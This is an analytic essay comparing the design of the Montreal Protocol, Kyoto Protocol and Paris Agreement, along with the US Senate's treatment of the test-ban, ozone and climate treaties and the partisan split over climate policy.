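Acid rain is good evidence that a powerful industry can lose when the policy divides it. Limits on sulfur hurt mines in Illinois and Appalachia but brought new customers to mines in Wyoming, and utilities could obey the law and keep burning coal. Limits on carbon dioxide threaten all coal companies, because all coal releases a great deal of it. The substitute explanation accounts for the low cost of the sulfur limits but not for when they passed, since low-sulfur coal was getting cheaper all through the 1980s while Congress did nothing. Changes in the White House and the Senate leadership explain the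 timing better. The partisan sorting explanation also fits, since the dispute was between regions, both parties voted for the law, and it survived several changes of party in the White House. Visible harm again explains little. Newspapers carried pictures of dead lakes and bare trees for a decade before Congress acted, and the worst damage came from particles too small to see.

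## Treaty design: the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto and Paris

The Montreal Protocol changed what countries did, unlike the Helsinki Protocol on sulfur. Its admirers often credit its terms, but CFCs were also much easier to give up than coal and oil.

| | Montreal (1987) | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it controls** | Production and consumption of listed chemicals | Emissions of six greenhouse gases | Whatever each country pledges |
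| **Who has limits** | Everyone, with extra time for developing countries | Industrial countries | Everyone pledges, but nobody has to meet the pledge |
| **Schedule** | Cuts by fixed dates | Average emissions for 2008–2012 | New pledges every five years |
| **Tightening** | Faster cuts bind all members; new chemicals need ratification | New targets need ratification | Each country decides |
| **Trade with outsiders** | Banned for the chemicals and some products | No rule | No rule |
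| **Money for poorer countries** | A fund covers the extra cost of complying | Credits for projects that cut emissions | Rich countries must provide finance, but have no individual shares |
| **Monitoring** | Yearly reports on production and trade | Yearly emissions reports, checked by experts | Reports every two years, checked by experts |
| **Breaches** | Help, warnings, then loss of trading rights | A larger cut in the next period | A committee that cannot punish |
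| **Exit** | After four years, with a year's notice | After three years, with a year's notice | After three years, with a year's notice |

On paper, leaving Montreal is about as easy as leaving Paris. But a country that left Montreal would face the trade ban.

### What Montreal counts

Inspectors could not measure the CFCs leaking from millions of refrigerators and air conditioners, often years after purchase. Montreal's negotiators therefore limited production and "consumption", which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. Governments can get all three figures from a few factories and the customs office. The treaty weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a ton of halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, counts as ten tons of the refrigerant CFC-11.

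The treaty needs limits on both production and consumption. Producing countries could have kept the shrinking supply for themselves if only production were limited, or kept making as much as they could sell abroad if only consumption were. The definition of consumption also penalized sales to countries outside the treaty, because from 1993 members could no longer subtract those exports. If 10 of the 30 exported tons went to such a country, the exporter's consumption would be 100 tons instead of 90.

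Kyoto limited emissions directly. This works reasonably well for carbon dioxide from fuel, because the amount burned determines the emissions, but much less well for methane from cattle and rice fields.

### Tightening the limits

The 1987 text froze consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then required a 20 percent cut from mid-1993 and a 50 percent cut from mid-1998. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end production and consumption by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996.

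The Montreal Protocol's members could tighten its limits quickly because of a procedure called adjustment. Once they agree to cut a listed chemical faster, the new schedule binds all of them six months after formal notice, with no new ratification. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting tightened the limits on the original CFCs by adjustment and added ten more CFCs and two solvents by amendment.

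If members can't agree on an adjustment, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Members have never voted on anything under the protocol, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), but a government that might lose a vote has a reason to compromise.

Climate negotiators cannot fall back on a vote because they never agreed on voting rules for the 1992 convention. The UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, COP31, ended without an overall agreement. Daily Maverick's *Longest-ever UN climate talks collapse over fossil fuels and funding* (2026) reports that the hosts dropped a call for a faster phaseout of fossil fuels after Saudi Arabia, India and China objected. The EU, Britain and several developing countries then rejected the text because it did not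 mention fossil fuels.

The Montreal Protocol's members also get regular advice on what is technically possible. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its committees have more than 150 volunteer experts, many of them from companies that use the chemicals. Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations, gives these panels much of the credit for the later tightening of the protocol's controls, because engineers could show one another which alternatives worked.

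The panels also report which uses still lack alternatives. Aircraft still carry halon-1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo holds, and designs now in production will need it for at least 50 years. Industrial countries stopped making it for this purpose in 1994, and the panel expects the recycled supply to run out around 2035.

### How a trade ban makes joining pay

Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They later stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and buying their refrigerators and air conditioners. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these rules changed governments' incentives.

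Suppose ten identical countries share the same air. Cutting pollution costs a country 12 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 2. If all ten cut, each gains 20 and pays 12, for a net gain of 8. But a country that stays out while the other nine cut gets 18. Staying out is better by 10 however many others join, so no country joins.

Now suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders. An outsider loses 5 for each member it can't trade with. A member loses only 1 for each outsider, because it can buy from other members instead.

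| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | −19 | 0 |
| **3** | −10 | −9 |
| **4** | −7 | −12 |
| **7** | 2 | −21 |
| **9** | 8 | −27 |

With four others in the treaty, for instance, a country that joins gets 10 from the five countries' cuts, pays 12 and loses 5 in trade with the remaining five, for a total of −7. If it stays out, it gets 8 from the others' cuts and loses 20 in trade, for a total of −12. Staying out is better until four others have joined. After that, joining is better, and each new member increases the loss from staying out.

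Getting to four is difficult because the first country to join would lose 19. A minimum membership rule solves this. If the treaty takes effect only when eight countries have ratified it, countries lose nothing by ratifying early, and the eighth gets 2 by joining, compared with 0 if there is no treaty. The last two then have a strong incentive to join. The Montreal Protocol had such a rule, and could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications by countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption.

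A threat to ban trade works only if members would carry it out. Barrett thought Montreal's members would, because the ban also stopped CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. Taiwan, which cannot join UN treaties, followed the rules anyway to protect its exports. Members hardly ever had to enforce the ban, as we would expect if Barrett was right. That also makes the ban's effect hard to measure.

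Doing the same for carbon dioxide would be harder, because making almost anything releases some. A ban on trade in all those goods would hurt members so badly that nobody would believe the threat. A tariff is more plausible. William Nordhaus calculated in 2015 that a "climate club" with a carbon price of $25 a ton could attract most countries by putting a tariff of a few percent on all imports from outsiders. But at a price of $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not hold the club together in his model. The EU now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and a few other products, under its own law.

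### Time and money for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person delay each of the original limits by ten years and increase their use in the meantime. China and India, which expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerator, considered this insufficient and did not join at first.

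In 1990 the Montreal Protocol's members created the Multilateral Fund to cover the "incremental" cost of complying, beyond what a company would have spent anyway. If a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of new equipment, and would soon have spent $400,000 replacing the old equipment, the fund can pay $600,000. It pays less if foreigners own part of the factory. The first three-year budget was $160 million, plus up to $80 million if more countries, chiefly China and India, joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The committee that approves the spending has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries, so neither side controls it.

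The fund and the trade ban both began to matter around 1990, so it is hard to tell which brought in the last large countries. China and India had big domestic markets and had openly asked for money, so the fund probably mattered more to them than to exporters like South Korea.

Kyoto funded emissions cuts in developing countries mainly by letting companies in rich countries buy credits from projects there. This worked badly for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The legal scholar Michael Wara estimated in 2007 that buyers would pay up to €4.7 billion for credits from burning the gas, while the equipment and its operation would cost less than €100 million. Some factories seemed to be making extra HCFC-22 to earn more credits, and the EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund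 avoided this problem because it pays the cost of a change, not the market value of the result.

Scale also accounts for much of the difference. In 2024 climate negotiators set a goal of $300 billion a year for developing countries, about 1,300 times what the Multilateral Fund will have each year from 2027. According to allAfrica, the Antalya conference ended without a clear plan for raising or delivering the money. Montreal's cost-sharing rules might not work for a sum that large.

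### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

Kyoto gave each industrial country its own emissions target for 2008–2012, from an 8 percent cut for the European Community to a 10 percent increase for Iceland, and let countries trade permits. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrial countries that produced 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for 36 percent, so once it refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. After Russia ratified, the protocol took effect in February 2005, less than three years before the target period began.

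Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target by 10 million tons would have to cut an extra 13 million tons in the next period. But each country also had to consent to its target for that period, so it could ask for one that was 13 million tons looser, or refuse to have one.

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were roughly 17 percent above it. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, said that complying would require about 14 billion Canadian dollars' worth of permits from abroad, and that Canada would leave Kyoto instead. Its withdrawal took effect a year later, two weeks before the commitment period ended, so it never faced the weak penalty for missing its target.

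Igor Shishlov and two colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that had Kyoto targets and stayed in the treaty to the end met them, though nine did so only by using permits or credits from elsewhere. There were no failures partly because the country that was going to miss its target had withdrawn. The economic collapse of eastern Europe and the 2008 recession also helped countries comply.

Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined targets for Kyoto's second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment creating that period needed 144 ratifications and took effect on December 31, 2020, the day the period ended. Montreal's adjustment procedure would have brought it into force in six months, though governments might never have agreed to such a procedure for fossil fuels.

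### The case for Paris, and against it

The Paris negotiators gave up on setting targets for one another and let each country choose its own. Each country must submit a pledge every five years, which is supposed to go further than its last, and report on its progress. Governments also review every five years how far their combined efforts fall short. The treaty requires each country to take measures aimed at meeting its pledge, but not to meet it.

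Defenders of Paris can point to its broad participation. By Kyoto's second period, binding targets covered well under a fifth of the world's emissions. Paris covers nearly all of them, and China, which never accepted a limit under Kyoto, promised in 2025 to cut its emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035. A government that chooses its own pledge can choose one its parliament and industries will accept. A stricter treaty would not have brought stricter policy if the largest emitters had refused to join it. When the United States left in 2020, no other country followed. A treaty with such light obligations can also keep the reporting and negotiations going until clean technology makes deeper cuts attractive.

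Expected warming has also fallen. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8°C this century under existing policies, compared with projections of 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Cheaper solar power, wind power and batteries account for much of the drop, and it is unclear how much of it would have happened without the agreement.

Governments that set their own targets tend to promise roughly what they already expect to do, the same difficulty that Downs and his coauthors described with the school orchestras. Their current plans fall far short of the cuts needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. Only about a dozen of the 195 members submitted their 2035 pledges by the February 2025 deadline, and the others faced no penalty.

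Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the review process in a 2016 experiment in which groups of volunteers had to contribute money to avoid a shared loss. When volunteers could comment on one another's pledges, they set higher targets and pledged more but contributed hardly any more. Review may work better outside the laboratory, because voters, journalists and courts can hold real governments to a pledge. Still, the experiment suggests that higher pledges are poor evidence of greater effort.

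Ani Dasgupta of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, called the Antalya conference "a failure of political leadership, not a failure of the Paris Agreement" (quoted in Common Dreams, *'COP32 Must Not Repeat This Betrayal,' Campaigners Say After Failed Climate Summit*). He is right that countries' pledges stand whether or not the yearly conference agrees on anything. But any large group of governments has a few unwilling leaders, and the Paris Agreement gives the other governments no way to act collectively without them.

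### Illegal CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol's toughest enforcement problem before 2018 was Russia, which told the other members in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs on time. The other members restricted Russia's exports, and foreign donors paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. This combination of pressure and help worked with a government that had admitted the problem.

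In May 2018 the American scientist Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons a year, or 25 percent, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators could not explain the increase, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again without reporting it, in breach of the Montreal Protocol.

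The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then contacted Chinese companies that made insulating foam. Eighteen said they used CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the extra emissions to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

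China inspected foam makers, shut down illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. By 2019, global CFC-11 emissions were about 18,000 tons a year below their 2014–2017 average, and scientists concluded that the ozone layer had probably avoided a substantial delay in its recovery.

The treaty helped here by giving other governments clear rules to appeal to and China a reason to act, since China had accepted both the ban and money to carry it out. But the treaty's own reporting system missed the production completely. Scientists who were measuring the air partly for other purposes discovered it, and they could trace it only because two stations happened to be downwind. Nobody ever located the rest of the extra emissions with confidence.

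A similar gap remains for HFC-23. Atmospheric measurements indicated emissions of about 15,900 tons in 2018, while reported controls implied about 2,400. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, meeting in Kigali in November 2026, asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they failed to agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

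In November 2025, the Montreal Protocol's members used the treaty's harshest penalty for the first time when they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs. North Korea trades so little that the suspension doesn't show whether members would do the same to a major economy.

### The same gases under two kinds of treaty

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs, allow an unusually close comparison of the Kyoto and Montreal treaty designs. Kyoto covered HFCs from the start, along with five other gases or groups of gases. By 2016 the world's consumption of HFCs was still growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). That October, in Kigali, the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to limit HFCs the same way they had limited CFCs.

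| | First limit | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Most industrial countries** | 10 percent cut in 2019 | 85 percent by 2036 |
| **Most developing countries, including China** | Freeze in 2024 | 80 percent by 2045 |
| **India, Pakistan, the Gulf states and some others** | Freeze in 2028 | 85 percent by 2047 |

The later start for the last group helped win over hot countries, which worried that alternatives to HFCs would not cool buildings well enough. A ban on trade in HFCs with countries outside the agreement is due to begin in 2033.

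HFC consumption and production peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The secretariat, which has an interest in the treaty's success, expects the Kigali Amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The comparison with Kyoto is some of the best evidence that treaty design matters, because both treaties cover the same gases, but it isn't a clean test. Kyoto set no limits for developing countries, where use was growing fastest. By 2016, when the amendment was adopted, chemical companies also had new refrigerants to sell and the EU was already restricting HFCs, so some of the decline would have happened without the amendment.

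The Kigali Amendment needed ratification because it added new chemicals to the protocol. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Ukraine were among the 22 that had not.

### Why the fund shrank in 2026

At the same November meeting, governments agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, down from a record $965 million for 2024–2026. The new total includes $360 million in new contributions and $335 million in unspent money. About half of the earlier total was also unspent money, mainly because the pandemic had delayed projects. New contributions therefore fell by about a quarter, from roughly $480 million. Slightly more than half of the overall drop came from having less unspent money to carry forward.

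The Ozone Secretariat did not explain the reduction when it announced the result, but donors had made their views clear in July. Australia and the United States argued that the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed. New Zealand complained that overestimates left large sums unspent. Donors wanted estimates based on countries' actual consumption, which is often well below what the treaty allows. Several were also short of money at home. Most likely, tight budgets made donors want to pay less and the unspent money gave them an argument for it.

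Developing countries and the technical panel had very different views of how much funding was needed. The panel first estimated that developing countries would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for the three years, then lowered this to $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, allAfrica reported from the talks. The agreed sum is 57 percent of the panel's lowest figure, $1.23 billion. EIA had recommended about $965 million again, according to KT Press.

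Both sides have some evidence. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) acknowledges that developing countries were ahead of schedule in cutting HCFCs, which supports the donors, but it calls the unspent money a missed opportunity to cut faster. Small countries also told the July meeting that training technicians and checking imports costs them nearly as much as it costs larger countries.

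The smaller budget comes as developing countries face two demanding deadlines. They have to end nearly all use of HCFCs by 2030, and most of them have to make their first actual cut in HFCs, of 10 percent, in 2029. If they meet both deadlines and money is again left over, that will suggest the donors were right about the estimates.

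## How the United States Senate treated the test ban, ozone and climate treaties

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one. The Senate has voted on five of the treaties in these cases. It also voted once, in 1997, on what a future climate treaty should contain.

| Date | Agreement | Vote | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **September 24, 1963** | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 80–19 | For: 55 Democrats, 25 Republicans. Against: 11 Democrats, 8 Republicans |
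| **March 14, 1988** | Montreal Protocol | 83–0 | Nobody against |
| **October 7, 1992** | UN climate convention | Unanimous | No roll call |
| **July 25, 1997** | Byrd–Hagel resolution | 95–0 | For: 54 Republicans, 41 Democrats |
| **October 13, 1999** | CTBT | 48–51 | For: 44 Democrats, 4 Republicans. Against: 50 Republicans, 1 independent. One Democrat voted "present" |
| **September 21, 2022** | Kigali Amendment | 69–27 | For: 46 Democrats, 21 Republicans, 2 independents. Against: 27 Republicans |
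| **Signed 1998** | Kyoto Protocol | Never submitted | – |
| **Joined 2016 and 2021** | Paris Agreement | Never submitted | – |

The Senate voted on the ozone treaty after only two minutes of debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) gives the vote on the 1992 climate convention as 92–0, but there was no roll call, so there is no official list of names to check that count against.

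About three-quarters of the Republican senators who voted on the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 supported it. Only 7 percent supported the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1999, but 44 percent voted for the Kigali Amendment in 2022, even though climate change divided the parties far more deeply by then.

### What Kennedy promised the generals

Many senators distrusted the Soviet Union and wanted to know whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, thought the 1963 test ban was safe. The chiefs were not enthusiastic. Curtis LeMay of the air force told senators that he would probably have opposed the treaty if the government had not already committed itself. The chiefs agreed to support it in return for four "safeguards":

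- a large and continuing program of underground tests
- well-funded weapons laboratories that could keep their best scientists
- readiness to resume atmospheric testing quickly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty
- better equipment for detecting violations

Kennedy accepted all four and confirmed them in a letter to the Senate's leaders, which the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, read aloud during the debate. The government kept these promises. It launched its first satellites for detecting nuclear explosions a week after the treaty took effect, and it maintained a Pacific base for atmospheric tests for years.

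The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave up atmospheric tests in return for a promise of more underground tests, which helps explain why the 1963 test ban treaty did so little to limit weapons.

### Why the CTBT failed in 1999

Bill Clinton tried Kennedy's approach with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). In 1995 he announced six safeguards, including money for the nuclear weapons laboratories and the option of leaving the treaty if the country could no longer be sure of a crucial weapon without testing it. But Kennedy's first promise to the Joint Chiefs of Staff had been to continue underground testing, which the CTBT would end.

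Clinton sent the test ban treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to act on it for two years. He wanted Clinton to submit the Kyoto Protocol and changes to a missile defense treaty first, so that the Senate could defeat them. Democrats demanded hearings and a vote. At the end of September 1999, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, who opposed the treaty, suddenly offered them a vote within two weeks. They accepted, then found they were far short of the 67 votes they needed.

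Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a delay on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, but changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and a few Republicans refused. USIS's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) describes how a compromise to put off the treaty until 2001 fell apart on the day of the vote. The test ban was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

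Opponents raised two main objections in the few days of hearings. The first was that other countries might cheat with tests too small to detect. The CIA had recently concluded that it could not reliably monitor very small Russian explosions. The second was that American warheads might deteriorate. The government planned to check them with computer models and laboratory experiments, but the directors of the weapons laboratories could not yet guarantee that this would work.

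Lott said afterwards that the vote was about the treaty's substance. Kimball (2009), in *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, puts more of the blame on political mistakes by the treaty's supporters, partisan divisions and senators' failure to study the issues. Kimball campaigned for the treaty, so he has a reason to play down the objections to it. But the timing supports him, since few senators could have mastered the issues in two weeks. In April 1997, after months of bargaining with Republican leaders, a Senate with the same party balance had approved a treaty banning chemical weapons by 74 votes to 26.

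The objections still mattered to some senators. Richard Lugar of Indiana, the Republican who had done the most for arms control, voted for the chemical weapons treaty but against the CTBT. More time might have won over some Republicans, but supporters were 19 votes short.

### The two conditions in Byrd–Hagel

Robert Byrd, the West Virginia Democrat who had blocked acid-rain bills in the 1980s, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, wrote the 1997 resolution that George W. Bush later cited against Kyoto. It expressed the "sense of the Senate", which is an opinion without legal force, and Clinton signed Kyoto the next year anyway. The Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) has the full text and debate. Under the resolution, the United States should not sign a climate agreement if either of these was true:

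- It required new emissions limits from industrial countries without also requiring "new specific scheduled commitments" from developing countries "within the same compliance period".
- It would seriously harm the American economy.

The senators also wanted any treaty to come with an estimate of its costs and a list of the laws and regulations it would require.

The resolution took no position on climate science, and its two sponsors disagreed about the science. Hagel told the Senate that scientists had not established that there was a problem. Byrd thought people were probably warming the climate and wanted every large emitter to start acting immediately. The 95 senators who voted for the resolution included some who wanted a stronger treaty. John Kerry of Massachusetts, who voted yes, said the resolution was about how to reduce greenhouse gases, "not whether", but added that some of its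 supporters did not want any treaty.

Byrd and Kerry also disagreed about the first condition. Byrd said developing countries would not have to make the same cuts as rich ones and could begin with modest limits. Kerry understood "the same compliance period" to allow a poor country several extra years if it was making an honest effort. He then suggested that the resolution was consistent with the Berlin Mandate, the 1995 agreement that exempted developing countries from new commitments in the Kyoto talks. Byrd replied that it was not consistent and that a promise to negotiate later was unacceptable.

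On a strict reading, even the Montreal Protocol would have failed the first condition, because it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. On Kerry's reading it might have passed, since those countries accepted binding limits. Kyoto failed on either reading because it set no limits for developing countries.

The concern about developing countries was reasonable. Hagel warned that China would overtake the United States as the largest emitter by 2015, and China did so around 2006. But industrial countries had produced most of the carbon dioxide already in the air, and the Montreal Protocol had worked by having them act first. The second condition was harder to apply because the resolution did not define serious harm and the administration had not produced a cost estimate.

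Bush was right that Kyoto did not meet the Senate's terms. The vote did not show that senators opposed every binding climate treaty, but a version acceptable to Byrd probably could not have won 67 votes. China was refusing binding limits, and Hagel also opposed emissions trading, which would have made the cuts cheaper.

### A domestic law before the treaty

For the Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs, domestic law instead came before the Senate vote. In December 2020 Congress passed, and Donald Trump signed, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which requires the EPA to cut American production and consumption of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036, the same final cut the amendment requires. The EPA had already given companies their first HFC allowances when the Senate voted on the amendment in September 2022.

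Senators could therefore approve the amendment without imposing new domestic rules. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican who voted for it, noted in the Congressional Record's *Treaty Document No. 117-1* (2022) that ratification gave the EPA no new authority and required no new law.

American chemical companies such as Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business, wanted the Senate to ratify the Kigali Amendment because they made replacements for HFCs and hoped to sell them abroad. If the United States had stayed out, the amendment's trade rules would have restricted their business with member countries from 2033. The IIR's *US Senate votes to ratify the Kigali Amendment* reports industry estimates that ratification would create 33,000 manufacturing jobs and bring $12.5 billion of investment. The companies had a reason to estimate high, but their support gave Republicans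 a business argument for a climate treaty. Supporters ranged from environmental groups to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

These arguments had not persuaded Trump. Some Republicans asked him to send the amendment to the Senate, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022). Joe Biden submitted it in 2021.

China's status came up, as it had in 1997. Before the final vote, senators agreed 96–0 to declare that China is not a developing country. They also required the secretary of state to propose removing it from the Montreal Protocol's list of developing countries. The condition was easy to accept because other countries did not have to agree to the proposal. John Barrasso of Wyoming, who had helped manage the 2020 law in committee, still objected to China's easier terms and voted against the treaty.

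The amendment passed with five votes to spare. By the standard of Downs and his coauthors, ratification changed little inside the United States, because the 2020 law already required the cuts. The law also made the treaty politically possible.

### In and out of the climate treaties

George H. W. Bush ratified the climate convention six days after the Senate's vote, making the United States the first industrial country to join. American membership in the Paris Agreement has depended entirely on who was president.

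| | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Climate convention** | Ratified October 1992 | February 27, 2026 | Due February 27, 2027 |
| **Paris, first time** | September 2016 | November 2019 | November 4, 2020 |
| **Paris, second time** | February 2021 | January 27, 2025 | January 27, 2026 |

On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave the climate convention and 65 other international bodies. The convention requires a year's written notice, which the United Nations (2026) received on February 27. The United States is therefore still a member in December 2026, though it has stopped paying its dues and sending delegations.

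Lawyers disagree about whether Trump can withdraw from a treaty on his own. The Constitution contains no rule about leaving a treaty. When Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had the power. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own and that most lawyers think they are allowed to. Congress could try to pass a law to stop them, as it did for NATO in 2023.

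It is also unclear whether a later president could rejoin the climate convention without a new Senate vote. The law professor Jean Galbraith argues that the Senate's 1992 consent is still valid, which would let a president rejoin 90 days after filing the papers. Oona Hathaway of Yale agrees, and points out that presidents have left and rejoined the International Labour Organization and UNESCO without a new vote. These precedents are imperfect because the United States first joined both organizations through acts of Congress, not Senate-approved treaties. No court has tested Galbraith's argument, and Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thinks the United States could not rejoin without the Senate's approval.

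Only members of the climate convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so if a future president needs 67 Senate votes to return to the convention, rejoining Paris will take more than a signature and a 30-day wait. Barack Obama's government argued that Paris itself did not need a Senate vote because its emissions targets were not binding. That argument would have been much harder to make for a treaty with binding limits like Kyoto's.

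### Does Senate approval make a policy last?

The Senate unanimously approved both the Montreal Protocol and the climate convention, and both allow members to leave with a year's notice. Senate approval therefore cannot explain why the United States is leaving the convention but still belongs to the protocol. US delegates were arguing over the ozone fund in July 2026.

Unanimous votes can also mean different things. The Global Climate Coalition, the industry group that later fought Kyoto, endorsed ratifying the climate convention in 1992, according to Climate Files' *1992 GCC UN Framework Convention on Climate Change Statement*. The coalition worried about how governments would interpret the convention, but the treaty demanded so little that industry and the Senate could easily support it.

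In 1990 Congress wrote the Montreal Protocol's phaseout of ozone-depleting chemicals into the Clean Air Act. A president who left the treaty would still have to enforce that law, and American exporters would face the treaty's trade restrictions. Congress never passed a comparable law to carry out the climate convention.

Senate approval may still have delayed the exit from the convention. Trump left the Paris Agreement in his first term but stayed in the convention. The legal uncertainty may have been one reason, and another may have been that leaving a treaty without emissions limits would have gained him little. The two-thirds rule makes treaties hard to join, but it is unclear whether it also makes them hard to leave.

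The CTBT shows that a policy can also last without the Senate's approval. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992, seven years before the Senate rejected the treaty. Congress started a moratorium in 1992 with a law that would ban all tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the ban, but every president since then has chosen not to test. Even the Republicans who voted against the treaty generally wanted to continue the moratorium, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999).

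## Why ozone policy stayed bipartisan and climate policy divided the parties

Republicans and Democrats in Congress disagreed about the environment in 1988, when the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, but far less than they do now. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members each year by how often they take its side on votes it selects. In the 1970s and 1980s the average Democrat scored roughly 20 to 30 points higher than the average Republican. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, trace how the gap grew to around 50 points by the mid-1990s and over 80 by 2015. The League looks for votes that separate its supporters from its opponents, so the scores exaggerate the division, but that can't easily explain why the gap tripled.

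Voters moved apart later and more slowly. Aaron McCright, Chenyang Xiao and Riley Dunlap used a survey that has asked Americans since the 1970s whether the government spends too much, too little or the right amount on the environment. Democrats always wanted more spending than Republicans. The gap held steady from 1974 to 1990 and then grew substantially through 2012, according to The Society Pages.

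Voters divided even later on climate change itself. In Gallup polls of the late 1990s, about half of each party thought the effects of global warming had already begun. The first two rows below are from the Gallup surveys that McCright and Dunlap (2011) analyzed, and the last two are from Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026).

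| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| **Effects of global warming have begun, 2001** | 60% | 49% |
| **Effects of global warming have begun, 2010** | 70% | 29% |
| **Climate change is doing Americans substantial harm, 2026** | 68% | 22% |
| **The federal government does too little about it, 2026** | 87% | 31% |

Jones (2026) reports in *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* that 44 percent of U.S. adults overall worried "a great deal" about climate change in 2026, close to the record of 46 percent in 2020.

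The split between party leaders on climate hardened gradually. In 1997 senators of both parties opposed the terms of the Kyoto Protocol, and as late as 2008 the Republican candidate for president, John McCain, promised to cap greenhouse gas emissions. When the House voted on a cap in 2009, only eight Republicans supported it.

### The attack on ozone science

Ozone policy could easily have divided the parties too. In 1989 the physicist Fred Singer wrote in the conservative magazine *National Review* that volcanoes might supply much of the chlorine in the stratosphere, which would make CFCs less important. The radio host Rush Limbaugh repeated this argument to millions of listeners. The argument was wrong because most volcanic chlorine is in a gas that dissolves in water, and rain removes nearly all of it before it reaches the stratosphere. Sherwood Rowland, who had discovered the danger from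 CFCs, pointed out in a 1993 lecture that over the previous 15 years scientists had rejected volcanoes as an important source of stratospheric chlorine.

During the 1992 campaign, George H. W. Bush mocked Al Gore, the Democratic candidate for vice president, as "Ozone Man", although Bush had sped up the CFC phaseout that February. After Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, several Republican members tried to undo the phaseout.

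| Introduced | Bill | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| **October 1994 and January 1995** | H.R. 5216 and H.R. 475, Tom DeLay of Texas | Repeal the whole ozone section of the Clean Air Act |
| **September 1995** | H.R. 2367, John Doolittle of California | Delay the end of CFC production from 1996 to 2000 |
| **November 1995** | H.R. 2645 | Stop the EPA from restricting certain refrigerants, whatever the treaty required |

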